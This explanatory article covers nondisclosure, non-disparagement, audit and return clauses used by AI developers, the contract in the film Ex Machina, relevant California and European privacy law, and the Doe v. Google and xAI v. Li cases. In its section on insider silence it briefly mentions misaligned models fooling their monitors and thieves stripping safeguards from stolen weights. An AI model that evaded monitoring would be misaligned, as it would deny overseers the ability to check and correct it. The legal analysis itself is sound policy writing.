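# Nondisclosure and audit clauses in AI development: what researchers and contractors may reveal

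## What the clauses say and whom they bind

Companies that develop AI systems usually require the people who work on them to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract or part of a contract that forbids a person to disclose defined information. NDAs are routine across the technology industry, and most of what they protect (source code, product plans, customer lists) interests only competitors. They have become a matter of public dispute in AI because some of the people who build the technology warn that it could become dangerous, and those who know most about the danger have usually signed an NDA.

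Besides requiring secrecy, some AI companies' contracts have forbidden staff to criticise the company, let the company search private devices for its files, or made an employee's shares depend on silence. The best-known disputes concern frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

### The clauses

The confidentiality clause in an imaginary contract between an AI developer (the Company) and one of its researchers (the Employee) might say: "The Employee will not disclose any non-public information about the Company's models, data or plans, during employment or afterwards." How much this forbids depends on how the contract defines the information. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed against a former researcher, its standard terms require employees to keep secret "any and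 all confidential knowledge, data or information" of the company, including anything non-public that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. That wording seems to cover almost everything that happens inside an AI laboratory. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) exempts information that is already public, or that the contractor already knew, worked out independently or lawfully obtained from someone else. Its duty of secrecy expires after five years unless the parties renew it in writing.

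A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the critic reveals no secret: "The Employee will not make any statement that could damage the reputation of the Company, its officers or its products." Defamation law already gives a company a remedy against damaging falsehoods, so the clause mostly adds power over opinions and true statements. A former employee who publicly agrees with a newspaper article criticising the company may be in breach. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement was stricter. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the document, wrote that it forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the NDA existed.

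An audit clause lets one party inspect the other's records, devices or accounts to check compliance. The imaginary contract includes this one: "On request, the Employee will give the Company access to any device or account on which the Employee has stored Company information." Real clauses vary widely in scope. xAI's employees agree to give access to their own systems "as reasonably requested", but only to verify that they have copied and deleted company files as the contract requires. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), a contract for vendor companies, has a paragraph headed "Records and Audit Rights", but it only requires the vendor to keep accurate records and allows Anthropic to examine the work the vendor delivers.

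Return-and-certification clauses apply when an employee leaves: "On the last day of work the Employee will return all Company materials, delete any remaining copies and sign a statement confirming both." At xAI, an employee who has kept company information on a personal computer must hand over a usable copy and then permanently delete what is left. xAI can also require a departing employee to sign a separate certificate confirming a diligent search. The certificate matters legally because a person who signs it while secretly keeping files has also made a false written statement, and xAI's suit pleads fraud alongside breach of contract.

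A contract can also attach a financial penalty to any of these promises: "If the Employee breaches this Agreement, the Company may cancel the Employee's vested shares without compensation." Vested equity means shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. At OpenAI, by Piper's account, a departing employee who refused to sign the exit agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all of their vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars". Such a clause also means that the former employee has to sue to recover the shares, because the company can cancel them on its own books, whereas it must persuade a court to stop a leak or award damages.

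| Clause | What it forbids or permits | When it applies | How the company learns of a breach | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Forbids disclosure of defined information | During the work and afterwards, for a fixed term or without limit | Security logs, leak inquiries, the press | Dismissal, a court order, damages |
| Non-disparagement | Forbids criticism, true or false | During employment, after it, or for life | The criticism is usually public | Damages, a court order, sometimes loss of equity |
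| Audit | Permits inspection of records, devices or accounts | On request, during the work or at exit | The person refuses access or withholds a password | A court order for access, damages |
| Return and certification | Requires return and deletion of materials, and a signed statement | At exit | Security logs, or a later search of devices | Court-ordered return, damages, a fraud claim |
| Loss of money | Permits the company to cancel equity or pay | After a breach, or after a refusal to sign | The company concludes that the person broke another clause | The loss itself, with no prior court ruling |

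How far a court will enforce these clauses depends heavily on two legal categories. A trade secret, as the U.S. Code (2021) defines it, is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation and from contractual bans. The two can overlap because an engineer who reports a dangerous test result to a regulator may have to describe a secret method to explain it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, extends "trade secret" to facts that an employee has only memorised, provided they meet the definition.

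### Who signs what

Employees often sign documents both when they join a company and when they leave. The first is a confidentiality agreement, which at xAI also transfers their inventions to the company. Departing employees may have to sign a certificate of return and, at some companies, a separate exit agreement containing new promises. A recruit who rejects the terms gives up a job offer, while a departing employee who does so may give up shares they have already earned.

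Contractors sign a services agreement instead. Anthropic's version for individuals has a confidentiality clause but no non-disparagement clause, no right to inspect the contractor's devices, and no express exception for whistleblowers. If the law compels a contractor to disclose something, the contractor must, where the law allows, warn Anthropic first and cooperate with its efforts to narrow the disclosure.

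Many people who work on AI systems have no contract with the developer. Data workers, who label data, rate model outputs or moderate content, often work for a vendor and make their promises to that vendor. Anthropic's vendor agreement requires the vendor to hold everyone who receives confidential information to the same duty of secrecy, and neither company may make a public statement about the agreement without the other's written approval. For most breaches, the agreement caps each side's liability at the total that Anthropic pays, but the cap does not apply to breaches of confidentiality. The vendor therefore has a strong motive to comply, since one worker's leak could cost it more than it earned from the whole contract. An individual contractor seems to face less liability. The contractor must compensate Anthropic for losses from a breach, though another section appears to limit that compensation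 to what Anthropic owes for the work in question.

Outside evaluators test a developer's models or safety practices without being part of the company. The terms that matter most to them in their access agreements concern publication. A right of publication approval lets the company decide whether the findings may appear at all, while a redaction right lets it remove only defined kinds of information from a report that will appear. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic was setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators at the lowest tier needed approval to publish. Those at the upper two could publish without it, subject to redactions that they could dispute in public. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had the highest tier.

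### Why developers want secrecy

The commercial argument for secrecy is that a leading model is very expensive to train and cheap to copy. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone who obtains the file and has enough computing power can run the model. xAI puts the cost of developing an advanced model at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and claims trade-secret protection for its weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model). As a plaintiff, xAI has good reason to present its secrets as valuable, but copying a model costs far less than training one whether or not xAI's claims are accurate.

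Developers also fear theft by their own staff. xAI alleges that the researcher it sued copied confidential files to personal storage three days before he resigned, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. The company says it found out through a routine review of security logs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported that a federal judge had dismissed, for the second time, a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging new hires to steal.

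Some information is also dangerous in itself. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue for much more openness, but they accept that describing the safeguards could help adversaries evade them, as well as misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend).

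Trade-secret law also gives developers a reason to require confidentiality, because it protects only owners who have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden on the separate suit, lists employees' confidentiality agreements among xAI's evidence of such measures, along with access controls and monitoring for unusual downloads. A developer that let its engineers talk freely would weaken its own case in a later suit over stolen secrets.

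These are good reasons for confidentiality clauses, for the return of files, and for an audit limited to checking that the files are gone. They do very little to justify non-disparagement clauses, because a former employee who calls the company reckless has given a competitor nothing to copy. Companies may also want these clauses to protect their reputation or to end a quarrel with a departing employee for good, but those are weaker grounds for silencing someone about a public danger.

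### Why insiders' silence matters

Outsiders cannot test a model that runs only inside the company that developed it, and developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to write code, generate training data and do AI research. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic described its Mythos model as widely used internally late in its development. While a model is used only internally, only staff know much of the important information about it, including how long it works without a human steering it, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anybody has tried to make the model fool its monitors. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose all of this, and argue that policymakers cannot assess the risks without it.

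Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a law review article mainly about discrimination by algorithms, already described proprietary secrecy as one of the central obstacles to holding AI companies to account. One of its examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his NDAs by revealing how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed. In a 2026 interview that NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* relayed, a Google DeepMind employee said of such disclosures that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms".

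Insiders can be wrong. An engineer may see one alarming test and not the repair that followed, or may be acting on a grudge. Disclosure also need not be public. Charnock and colleagues would have developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators, or to trusted third parties under NDAs. An NDA used this way increases what outsiders learn, because the developer would show them nothing without one. But the developer still decides what to hand over, and often to whom. Reuters reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A badly drafted confidentiality clause removes a check on these choices by making it unsafe for employees to report omissions.

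### Valid, enforced, silencing

When judging any of these clauses, it helps to ask separately whether a court would uphold it, whether anyone would enforce it, and whether it silences people anyway.

Some researchers at Google DeepMind in London have contracts that bar them for life from criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explained that section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The section may therefore protect a researcher who reports a danger to health and safety, but it may not help one who only objects to Google working for armed forces. Newer statutes, such as California's SB 53, also override contracts for some AI workers. A Google executive told staff on 30 October 2026 that the company would not use the clause against people who leave.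 One employee, speaking anonymously to a newspaper, doubted that the clause was enforceable and concluded that, if it was not, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

OpenAI's exit terms raise the same difficulty, with vested equity at stake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the company wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. If that is right, OpenAI never carried out its threat to cancel them. But people who left before the letter had only the contract's wording to guide them when they decided whether to sign and, later, whether to speak.

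## A contract with unlimited audit rights: the agreement in the film Ex Machina

The fictional contract in *Ex Machina* (2014), a science-fiction film directed by Alex Garland, grants an unlimited audit right in a single sentence. Caleb Smith, a programmer at a search company called Blue Book, wins a week at the remote estate of its chief executive, Nathan Bateman. Before Nathan will explain his research, he hands Caleb an NDA. According to Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, a transcript of the film, the signer agrees to "regular data audit with unlimited access". The stated purpose is to confirm that the signer has disclosed nothing, in public or in private, whether orally, in writing or electronically.

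Caleb says he needs a lawyer. Nathan tells him the clause is standard, then admits that it isn't and says Caleb doesn't have to sign. If he refuses, Nathan says, they can spend the week playing pool, and in about a year Caleb will find out what he missed and regret it for the rest of his life. Caleb signs, and only then learns that Nathan has built an AI and wants him to test it.

### What the clause permits

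There is no named auditor. Nathan could read Caleb's messages himself, or give them to Blue Book's security team or an outside firm.

"Unlimited access" to "data" could cover everything Caleb keeps on any device or account, including his medical records and messages from friends, even if he never stored a company file there. A court might read the clause as covering only Blue Book's own systems, which would make it fairly ordinary, but the wording doesn't require that reading.

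"Regular" could mean once a year or every night. Either way, Blue Book needs no suspicion to start an audit.

The stated purpose does very little to restrict the search. A company that wants to confirm that someone has told nobody anything can never stop looking, because the next unread message might contain a disclosure. A search to find out whether an engineer has deleted a file, by comparison, can end once the company has checked the places where the file might be. The clause also extends to speech, so even reading every message would not be enough, and Blue Book would need a recording of a dinner conversation to rule out a disclosure there.

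The sentence also has no end date, so the audits could continue after Caleb leaves Blue Book.

### Comparable wording in real contracts

No AI company appears to have published a contract with similar wording. Most employment contracts are private, so a stricter one may exist. The closest published terms are those that xAI quotes from its employee agreement and those in Meta's *Professional Services Agreement* (2023), a contract with a Toronto vendor that became public as a court exhibit.

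| | Film | xAI employees | Meta vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Not stated | The company | The company or its professional advisers |
| What | "Data", without limit | Personal systems that held company information | The vendor's records, plus systems and computers related to the work |
| When | "Regular" | "As reasonably requested" | On reasonable notice; records normally once a year at most |
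| Purpose | To confirm that no disclosure has occurred | To verify copying and deletion | To verify compliance with the contract and the law |
| End | Not stated | No date, but the purpose ends with deletion | No date; the right survives the contract |

The annual limit in Meta's terms applies to inspections of records. A separate sentence, with no annual limit, gives Meta access to the computers of the vendor and its workers, but only to systems related to the work and only as far as necessary for an audit.

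Employers claim something close to unlimited access to their own equipment. SHRM's *Electronic Communication Policy Acknowledgment*, a template from an association of human-resources professionals, reserves the right to "review, audit, intercept, access and disclose all matters" on company equipment, at any time and without notice. Anthropic requires its vendors to tell their staff that it monitors and logs access to its internal systems. Most courts have found that employees have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a work computer or work email account, especially where the employer has told them about the monitoring, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Caleb's clause is unusual because it extends to his private devices and accounts.

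### The clause under California law

If a California employer put Caleb's sentence into a real contract, a worker could sue under the state constitution, which lists privacy among people's inalienable rights. The California Supreme Court held in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) that people can enforce this right against private organisations as well as the government. The worker must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion. The employer can argue that it had a good enough reason, and the worker can reply that a less intrusive method would have worked.

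Signing an audit clause mostly affects how much privacy a worker can reasonably expect. *Computers and Privacy*, the California Chamber of Commerce's guidance for employers, discusses *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), in which a dismissed employee wanted to delete his family's data from a company-supplied home computer before returning it. The court sided with the company, largely because he had signed a policy that allowed monitoring. EDRM's *Your Policy, Your Problem* (2025) describes a dispute in which the worker fared better. Her employer, Expel, claimed the right to read her personal emails in full because she had stored them on its device, but the court found that she had a protected privacy interest, since Expel's own policy allowed incidental personal use. Both cases involved company equipment, so an unlimited search of a worker's own phone should be much harder to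 defend.

The scope of surveillance also affects whether it is legal. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home hid a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The state supreme court ruled for the employer, partly because it had aimed the camera narrowly and used it only briefly, outside working hours. *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026), a law review article, concludes from the case that legality depends on the intensity, duration and intrusiveness of surveillance as well as on the employer's intent. Caleb's clause limits none of these.

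Labor Code section 980 is a more concrete obstacle. It protects "personal social media", which FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows to include text messages, emails, photographs and online accounts. An employer may not require or request that an employee or applicant reveal the password to a personal account, open the account in the employer's presence, or divulge what it contains. The employer also may not punish someone for refusing. A contract that demands all of this in advance is itself a request, so an employer would probably break section 980 by presenting Caleb's clause for signature.

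The section has two exceptions. An employer may ask for the password to a device it issued. It may also ask an employee to disclose personal material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of alleged misconduct or lawbreaking, if it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A "regular" audit does not start from an allegation. Winston & Strawn, the law firm that later represented xAI, concluded in *California Social Media Law Likely Does Not Protect Background Checks* (2013) that the investigation exception does not appear to cover general employment inquiries.

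Lawyers can still disagree about what an employer may do during a real investigation. CalChamber's *Restricted Access to Personal Social Media Account* advises that employers can then require an employee to log in. The statutory text seems to permit less, because it has an express exception for investigations in its ban on requests for content but not in its ban on requests for passwords. This may also be a problem for xAI, because the certificate its departing employees sign covers personal email systems. If xAI asked to look in someone's email account to verify a deletion, it would probably need to show it was investigating suspected misconduct.

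Enforcement depends largely on the worker. Fisher Phillips' *California Joins Maryland and Illinois in Restricting Employers' Access* notes that California's Labor Commissioner does not have to investigate violations, so employees can presumably sue directly.

Caleb could also argue that the clause is unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. California courts look for unfairness both in how the parties made the contract and in what it contains, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Caleb had no lawyer and no chance to negotiate, and Nathan first told him that the clause was standard. But Nathan also urged him to take his time and corrected the false statement before he signed, so Caleb could hardly claim surprise. His argument about the contract's content is stronger, since Blue Book gets permanent access to his private life to protect information that the clause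 does not define. A judge who agreed would probably strike out or narrow the audit clause, which could leave Caleb's promise of secrecy in force.

### Consent under US federal law

The federal Stored Communications Act (1986) forbids obtaining stored messages by entering an account on a communications service without authorisation. The ban does not apply when a user authorises access to messages that the user wrote or received. Caleb's signature looks like authorisation of this kind, so the clause is easier to defend under this Act than under California law. The Act does not require his friends' consent, because he can authorise access to anything they sent him.

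But courts have not treated every form of agreement as authorisation. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a fitness company read a former employee's private email after finding his password saved on a work computer. The company cited its monitoring policy, but the court held that a policy about company equipment did not authorise it to enter accounts on another company's servers. In *Pietrylo v. Hillstone* (2009), restaurant managers read a private online group with a password that an employee had given them. She testified that she had feared trouble if she refused. A jury found the access unauthorised, and the judge let the verdict stand.

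Caleb's agreement is more explicit than what either of those workers signed, though "data" still does not identify a particular account. Courts have also generally not applied the Act to files that exist only on a person's own phone or laptop, so disputes about those depend mostly on state law. According to *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether employers in every jurisdiction may search personal devices or email accounts, although a clearly worded policy helps them. California forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents, and Caleb cannot consent for the people he talks to.

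### Consent and proportion in Europe

European law gives the signature much less weight. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent counts only if a person gives it freely and for a specific purpose, and the person can withdraw it at any time. The UK has kept its own version of the law. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, considers consent from employees problematic in most cases because they depend on their employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. The phrase "unlimited access" is also far too broad to describe a specific purpose.

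An employer can instead rely on its legitimate interests. It must then show that the search is necessary for those interests and that the employee's rights do not outweigh them. Protecting an expensive model is a legitimate interest, but a company rarely needs to read someone's entire correspondence to do it. A phone is also likely to hold details about health, religion or sexual orientation, for which the GDPR requires stricter grounds. And the people who wrote to the employee have their own rights, which the employee cannot sign away.

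The European Court of Human Rights ruled on monitoring at work in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a messaging account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer recorded several days of his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of company resources. The court held by eleven votes to six that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life.

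The judgment tells national courts what to examine when an employer monitors communications:

- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began;
- how much it read, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
- whether its reasons were strong enough, with stronger ones needed for reading content than for logging traffic;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
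- what happened to the employee as a result, and whether the employer used what it found only for the stated purpose;
- what safeguards the employee had, in particular against the reading of content without warning.

Caleb received notice that audits would happen, whereas Romania's courts had not established that Bărbulescu did. A company with Caleb's clause would struggle on the other factors because it could read everything, indefinitely, without first trying a less intrusive check, and it has promised no safeguards. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states rather than private companies, so a worker would normally rely on these factors in a claim before a national court.

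### How an audit can expose a protected disclosure

An audit clause can undermine the legal protection for whistleblowers without forbidding anything. Suppose Caleb concludes that Nathan's experiment is dangerous and emails a regulator from his own account. Blue Book could not enforce his promise of silence against a protected report. But at the next audit, someone checking his sent mail for disclosures would find the email. The auditor would have to read it to decide whether the law protects it, and reading it would identify Caleb as the whistleblower.

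The auditor might not need to read it, because a call log showing the regulator's number could be enough. OpenAI's inspection of researchers' phones in 2026 shows that the problem also occurs outside films.

Laws against retaliation help only after it has happened, and a company can usually find another reason to dismiss or sideline someone. The audit might help Caleb if he sued, because a whistleblower usually has to prove that the employer knew about the report, and records of the audit could prove it. A careful company may therefore prefer not to know. But most of the damage probably happens earlier, when an employee who expects a search decides not to write to the regulator.

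Workers considering a report often consult a lawyer first, and courts have been more protective of those communications. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), an employer read emails that a worker had exchanged with her lawyer through a company laptop. According to *Employee Privacy Rights*, New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to infer meaningful consent from unclear or broadly worded policies, and added that even an explicit policy could not have entitled the employer to read those emails. Other courts have ruled differently where workers used company email accounts, so emails sent that way are less protected.

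### Is consent enough when refusal costs the job?

There is a reasonable case for holding Caleb to his signature. He is an educated adult, he read the clause aloud and he knew it was unusual. If he had refused, he would have kept his old job and lost only an opportunity that nobody owed him. AI researchers are often well paid and in demand, so they can turn an employer down more easily than most workers can. Some people would gladly accept intrusive checks in exchange for access to remarkable research, and forbidding that exchange seems paternalistic.

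The case gets weaker when a company asks a current employee to sign the same clause, because refusing could mean losing a salary, and perhaps a visa or unvested shares. A recruit is freer to refuse, but only while other employers offer better terms. If every frontier developer adopted the clause, a researcher could avoid it only by leaving the field.

Caleb also signed before he learned what the secret was, so he could not judge whether he might one day need to warn somebody about it. This is hard to avoid with NDAs, since a company can't reveal a secret before the recruit promises to keep it. But it could still tell the recruit exactly which devices it may search and why. Consent to one described search is better informed than consent to every search the company may want in future.

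Caleb can give up his own privacy, but even if his consent were fully free and informed, it is hard to see how he could consent for other people. His friends have not agreed to let Blue Book read what they told him, and members of the public who might be harmed if he keeps quiet have not agreed to go without a warning. So consent can justify checking for company files on a device that the employee chose to use for work, but not a general search of the employee's correspondence, however much the company pays.

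### A narrower clause that would probably stand

A company with valuable secrets still needs some way to recover stolen files. The following clause would serve that purpose and would probably survive in a California court:

> "If the Company has written grounds to suspect that the Employee has kept Company files without permission, it may appoint an independent examiner to look for them. The Company will first tell the Employee in writing what it suspects and which files it wants to find. The Employee may consult a lawyer and object to the examiner. The examiner may search only devices on which the Employee has stored Company files, and only for the files in the notice. Nobody will ask for the password to a personal account. The Employee will search such accounts privately and hand over any files listed in the notice. The examiner will tell the Company only whether the files were present,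 where they were, and whether the Employee sent them to anyone other than a lawyer or a public authority. The Company will use this information only to investigate the stated suspicion. The Company will pay for the search, which will last no more than 14 days. The examiner will then destroy all copies of the Employee's data. If the Employee refuses the search, the Company may ask a court to order one but may not cancel pay or shares because of the refusal. The Company's right to this search ends one year after the Employee leaves. Nothing in this Agreement limits legally protected reports of wrongdoing or danger."

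Instead of conducting "regular" audits, the employer must have a written suspicion to search. This requirement brings the search closer to California's exception for investigations and gives a European court a specific reason to weigh against the intrusion. The notice lets the employee challenge a search whose real purpose is to identify a critic.

A search limited to named files can be completed, unlike an attempt to confirm that the employee has disclosed nothing. The company also gives up any claim to read personal accounts. The employee's private search is a weaker check, because a dishonest person can leave things out, but it avoids the request for passwords that section 980 forbids. Some employers then ask for a sworn statement, which makes lying riskier.

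An independent examiner replaces the unnamed auditor so that managers never see the employee's messages. The restriction on the examiner's report matters just as much, because a list of everyone who received a file could reveal that the employee had complained to a regulator. The restriction also means the company would not learn of an improper disclosure if the recipient was a public authority. That seems acceptable, since a regulator is unlikely to buy trade secrets.

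The 14 days and the protection for lawyers' messages resemble limits in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), which governed the search of the former xAI researcher's devices. The one-year limit after departure is a matter of judgement. It gives the company time to notice a theft without leaving a former employee open to searches indefinitely.

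The ban on financial penalties makes refusal a real choice. In Europe, the company would still be unwise to rely on consent. It would therefore have to justify each search by its legitimate interests and treat the clause mainly as advance notice.

A determined thief could defeat this narrow clause, but an unlimited audit clause might not work much better. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reported xAI's allegation that the researcher handed over his devices and authorised a search after changing the password to an account that held the stolen files. A company dealing with someone who hides evidence needs a judge who can punish disobedience, and the narrow clause still allows it to go to court.

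## Confidentiality clauses in California courts: Doe v. Google and xAI v. Li

California judges have ruled on confidentiality clauses in two lawsuits involving AI developers. In *Doe v. Google*, workers challenged the company's secrecy rules as too broad, and a judge found that its main confidentiality agreement unlawfully restricted where they could work next. In *xAI v. Li*, xAI sued a former engineer to recover files, and five days later a judge ordered him to surrender his devices and accounts. xAI defined confidential information almost as broadly as Google did, but it fared better mainly because it sought particular files, while Google was defending an agreement that covered nearly everything its staff knew.

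### The workers' complaint against Google

"John Doe", an anonymous product manager, worked at one of the "other bets" that Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs alongside its main business, according to the *Fifth Amended PAGA Complaint* (2017). Google fired him in April 2016 and rehired him two months later. Semafor's *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* reported that Google had accused him of breaking its data classification guidelines, which forbade staff to disclose confidential information. He sued Google in December 2016, and two other workers later joined him. They sued under the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), a California law that lets workers seek penalties on the state's behalf when an employer breaks labour law.

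In *Doe v. Google, Inc* (2020), a California Court of Appeal case, the workers alleged that Google's rules stopped them from competing with it, reporting lawbreaking and speaking freely outside work. They argued that they could not even write a novel about Silicon Valley or reassure their parents that they earned enough to pay their bills. They also alleged that Google encouraged staff to report colleagues suspected of leaking through an internal programme called Stopleaks. Google's rules made an exception for discussing pay and conditions with colleagues and for reporting violations to government agencies, but the workers argued that it was meaningless because in practice Google threatened people for disclosing any information.

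Google first won by arguing that the dispute fell under federal labour law. The National Labor Relations Act protects workers who act together to improve their pay or conditions, and a federal board, rather than a state court, normally decides such cases. In September 2020 the Court of Appeal revived the claims, by two votes to one according to a summary on JD Supra. The majority reasoned that the California statutes protect people who act individually, and that the state has strong interests in letting them change jobs and report violations.

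The court also pointed to a gap in the federal Act. The board had ruled that the Act does not protect a nursing-home employee who reports concerns about patient care, because patient care is not a working condition. An engineer who reports that a model endangers the public would probably also be unprotected.

Meanwhile the board's regional director had brought her own complaint against Google. To settle it, Google agreed to post a notice for 60 days telling employees they could discuss pay and working conditions with the press. She had left out Doe's firing because he was a supervisor, and the Act does not protect supervisors.

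### What the judge made of Google's documents

Back in the trial court, the workers asked for a ruling on the documents alone, before trial. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion* (2022) addressed six of the documents.

| Document | The workers' objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Employment agreement | Banned disclosure of anything about Google that was "not generally known" | Unlawful restraint on work, but no proof that it blocked whistleblowing |
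| Exit certificate | Repeated the agreement's promises at departure | Unlawful restraint on work |
| Data Classification Guidelines | Gave information about pay the most restricted status | Not proved: unclear whether employees' own data was covered |
| Employee Communications Policy | Restricted talk about working conditions | Not proved: most versions had an express exception |
| Code of Conduct | Restricted talk about working conditions | Not proved: it did not define confidential employment information |
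| "You Said What?!" training | Told staff to avoid writing that Google had broken the law | Not proved: it did not forbid reports |

The workers won only on the issue of whether the clauses restrained them from working. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from practicing a lawful profession or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. California employers therefore cannot enforce noncompete clauses, which bar former employees from working for a rival.

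In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), the Court of Appeal extended this rule to a confidentiality clause. Brown's employer had defined confidential information as everything "usable in" the securities industry or that "relates to" it. Nobody could work in finance without using some of that information. An arbitrator declined to decide whether the clause was legal because he could not foresee what Brown would do in his next job. The Court of Appeal held that the next job was irrelevant because Brown was challenging the wording itself. It also held that the clause was in effect a noncompete, since it would have kept him out of his profession indefinitely.

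Google's definition of confidential information covered "any information in any form" that related to its business and was not generally known. The San Francisco judge accepted that this was narrower than the clause in Brown, which covered a whole industry, but still found the two comparable. Google argued that nothing in the agreement stopped people from describing their skills to a new employer. The judge answered that a contract can be void under section 16600 without an explicit ban.

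Google's position had some merit. An engineer can say that she builds recommendation systems without revealing how Google's work, and most of the software industry has nothing to do with Google's secrets. But much of an AI researcher's experience consists of knowing what has already failed. Someone who learned at Google that a training method breaks down on very large models would, on a literal reading, breach the agreement by steering a new employer away from it. A developer could avoid the problem by exempting general skills and knowledge from the definition of confidential information. The ruling does not bind other courts, but California's trial judges have to follow *Brown*, a published appeal decision.

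A void confidentiality clause also does not make a company's secrets free to take, since trade-secret law applies without any contract.

### Why the whistleblowing claims failed

The judge noticed that the confidentiality section of Google's agreement, read alone, purported to stop employees from reporting violations. A separate section fixed this by protecting communication with government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The data guidelines did not mention whistleblowing, but the judge was unwilling to find them unlawful for that reason alone.

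The training slides were harder to judge. One told staff to avoid messages concluding that Google had acted "illegally" or "negligently". In an exercise, an imaginary employee worried that Google was rushing an unsafe product to market, and trainees had to cut a passage about lawsuits and personal negligence from his email to his manager. The judge read this as advice about careless legal language, because the employee still raised his safety concern. That reading is fair, but a nervous employee could easily conclude from the slides that it is safer to write nothing.

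The judge contrasted the slides with allegations by workers at Juul, the e-cigarette company, that it had drilled employees in hiding evidence from government inspectors. Wording with a proper exception for whistleblowers will probably survive in court, so anyone challenging an AI developer needs evidence of what managers actually do. The Google workers had made allegations about managers' conduct, but the case settled before a trial could test them.

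Google paid $27 million to settle the case. Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* reported that $9 million went to the workers' lawyers. The state received three quarters of the remaining $17.66 million, and 96,939 employees shared the rest, at between $20 and $79 each. *Google's $27M PAGA Deal OK'd After Rare Calif. Agency Nod* (Atkins, 2023) reported that the judge who approved the deal cited the unusual support of California's labour agency. The sum was trivial for Google, but the lawsuit may have had more effect on the company's wording. Semafor noted that Google revised its data classification guidelines in 2017, though the federal complaint was also pending then.

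### What xAI accused Li of taking

Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first twenty or so engineers and helped to train Grok, its main model. xAI alleges that he copied its files on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) described the accusation as theft of the "entire code base". The company says that Li renamed and compressed the files, deleted his system logs, and later admitted all this in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present. These are a plaintiff's claims, but a written admission, if genuine, would be hard for Li to explain away.

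xAI relied on the confidentiality, return and access clauses in Li's employment agreement, and on his exit certificate. Another term helped xAI seek an order quickly. Employees agree that any violation would cause "immediate and irreparable injury", and that xAI may seek a court order without posting a bond. Normally, a company seeking an emergency order must show that money could not repair the harm, and must post a bond to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. A judge does not have to accept what the employee agreed to on either point, but xAI can cite it.

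Li might have used *Brown* to challenge xAI's broad definition of confidential information, but he would probably have gained little. xAI also sued under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which does not depend on the contract, and a duty to return copied files does not prevent anyone from working in their profession.

### How the court-ordered inspection worked

A company needs evidence before a court will order an inspection of someone's devices. The federal rules on electronic evidence do not give litigants routine access to an opponent's computers, and the committee that drafted them in 2006 warned judges to guard against undue intrusion. xAI's evidence included security logs, the certificate and the alleged admission.

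Judge Rita Lin heard both sides on 2 September 2025. Bloomberg Law reported that Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that the judge would issue an order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. A criminal investigation was under way. When a company searches under a private contract, no judge hears such objections before the search. The search permission that Li had signed for xAI two weeks before the hearing covered company files and any communication about AI.

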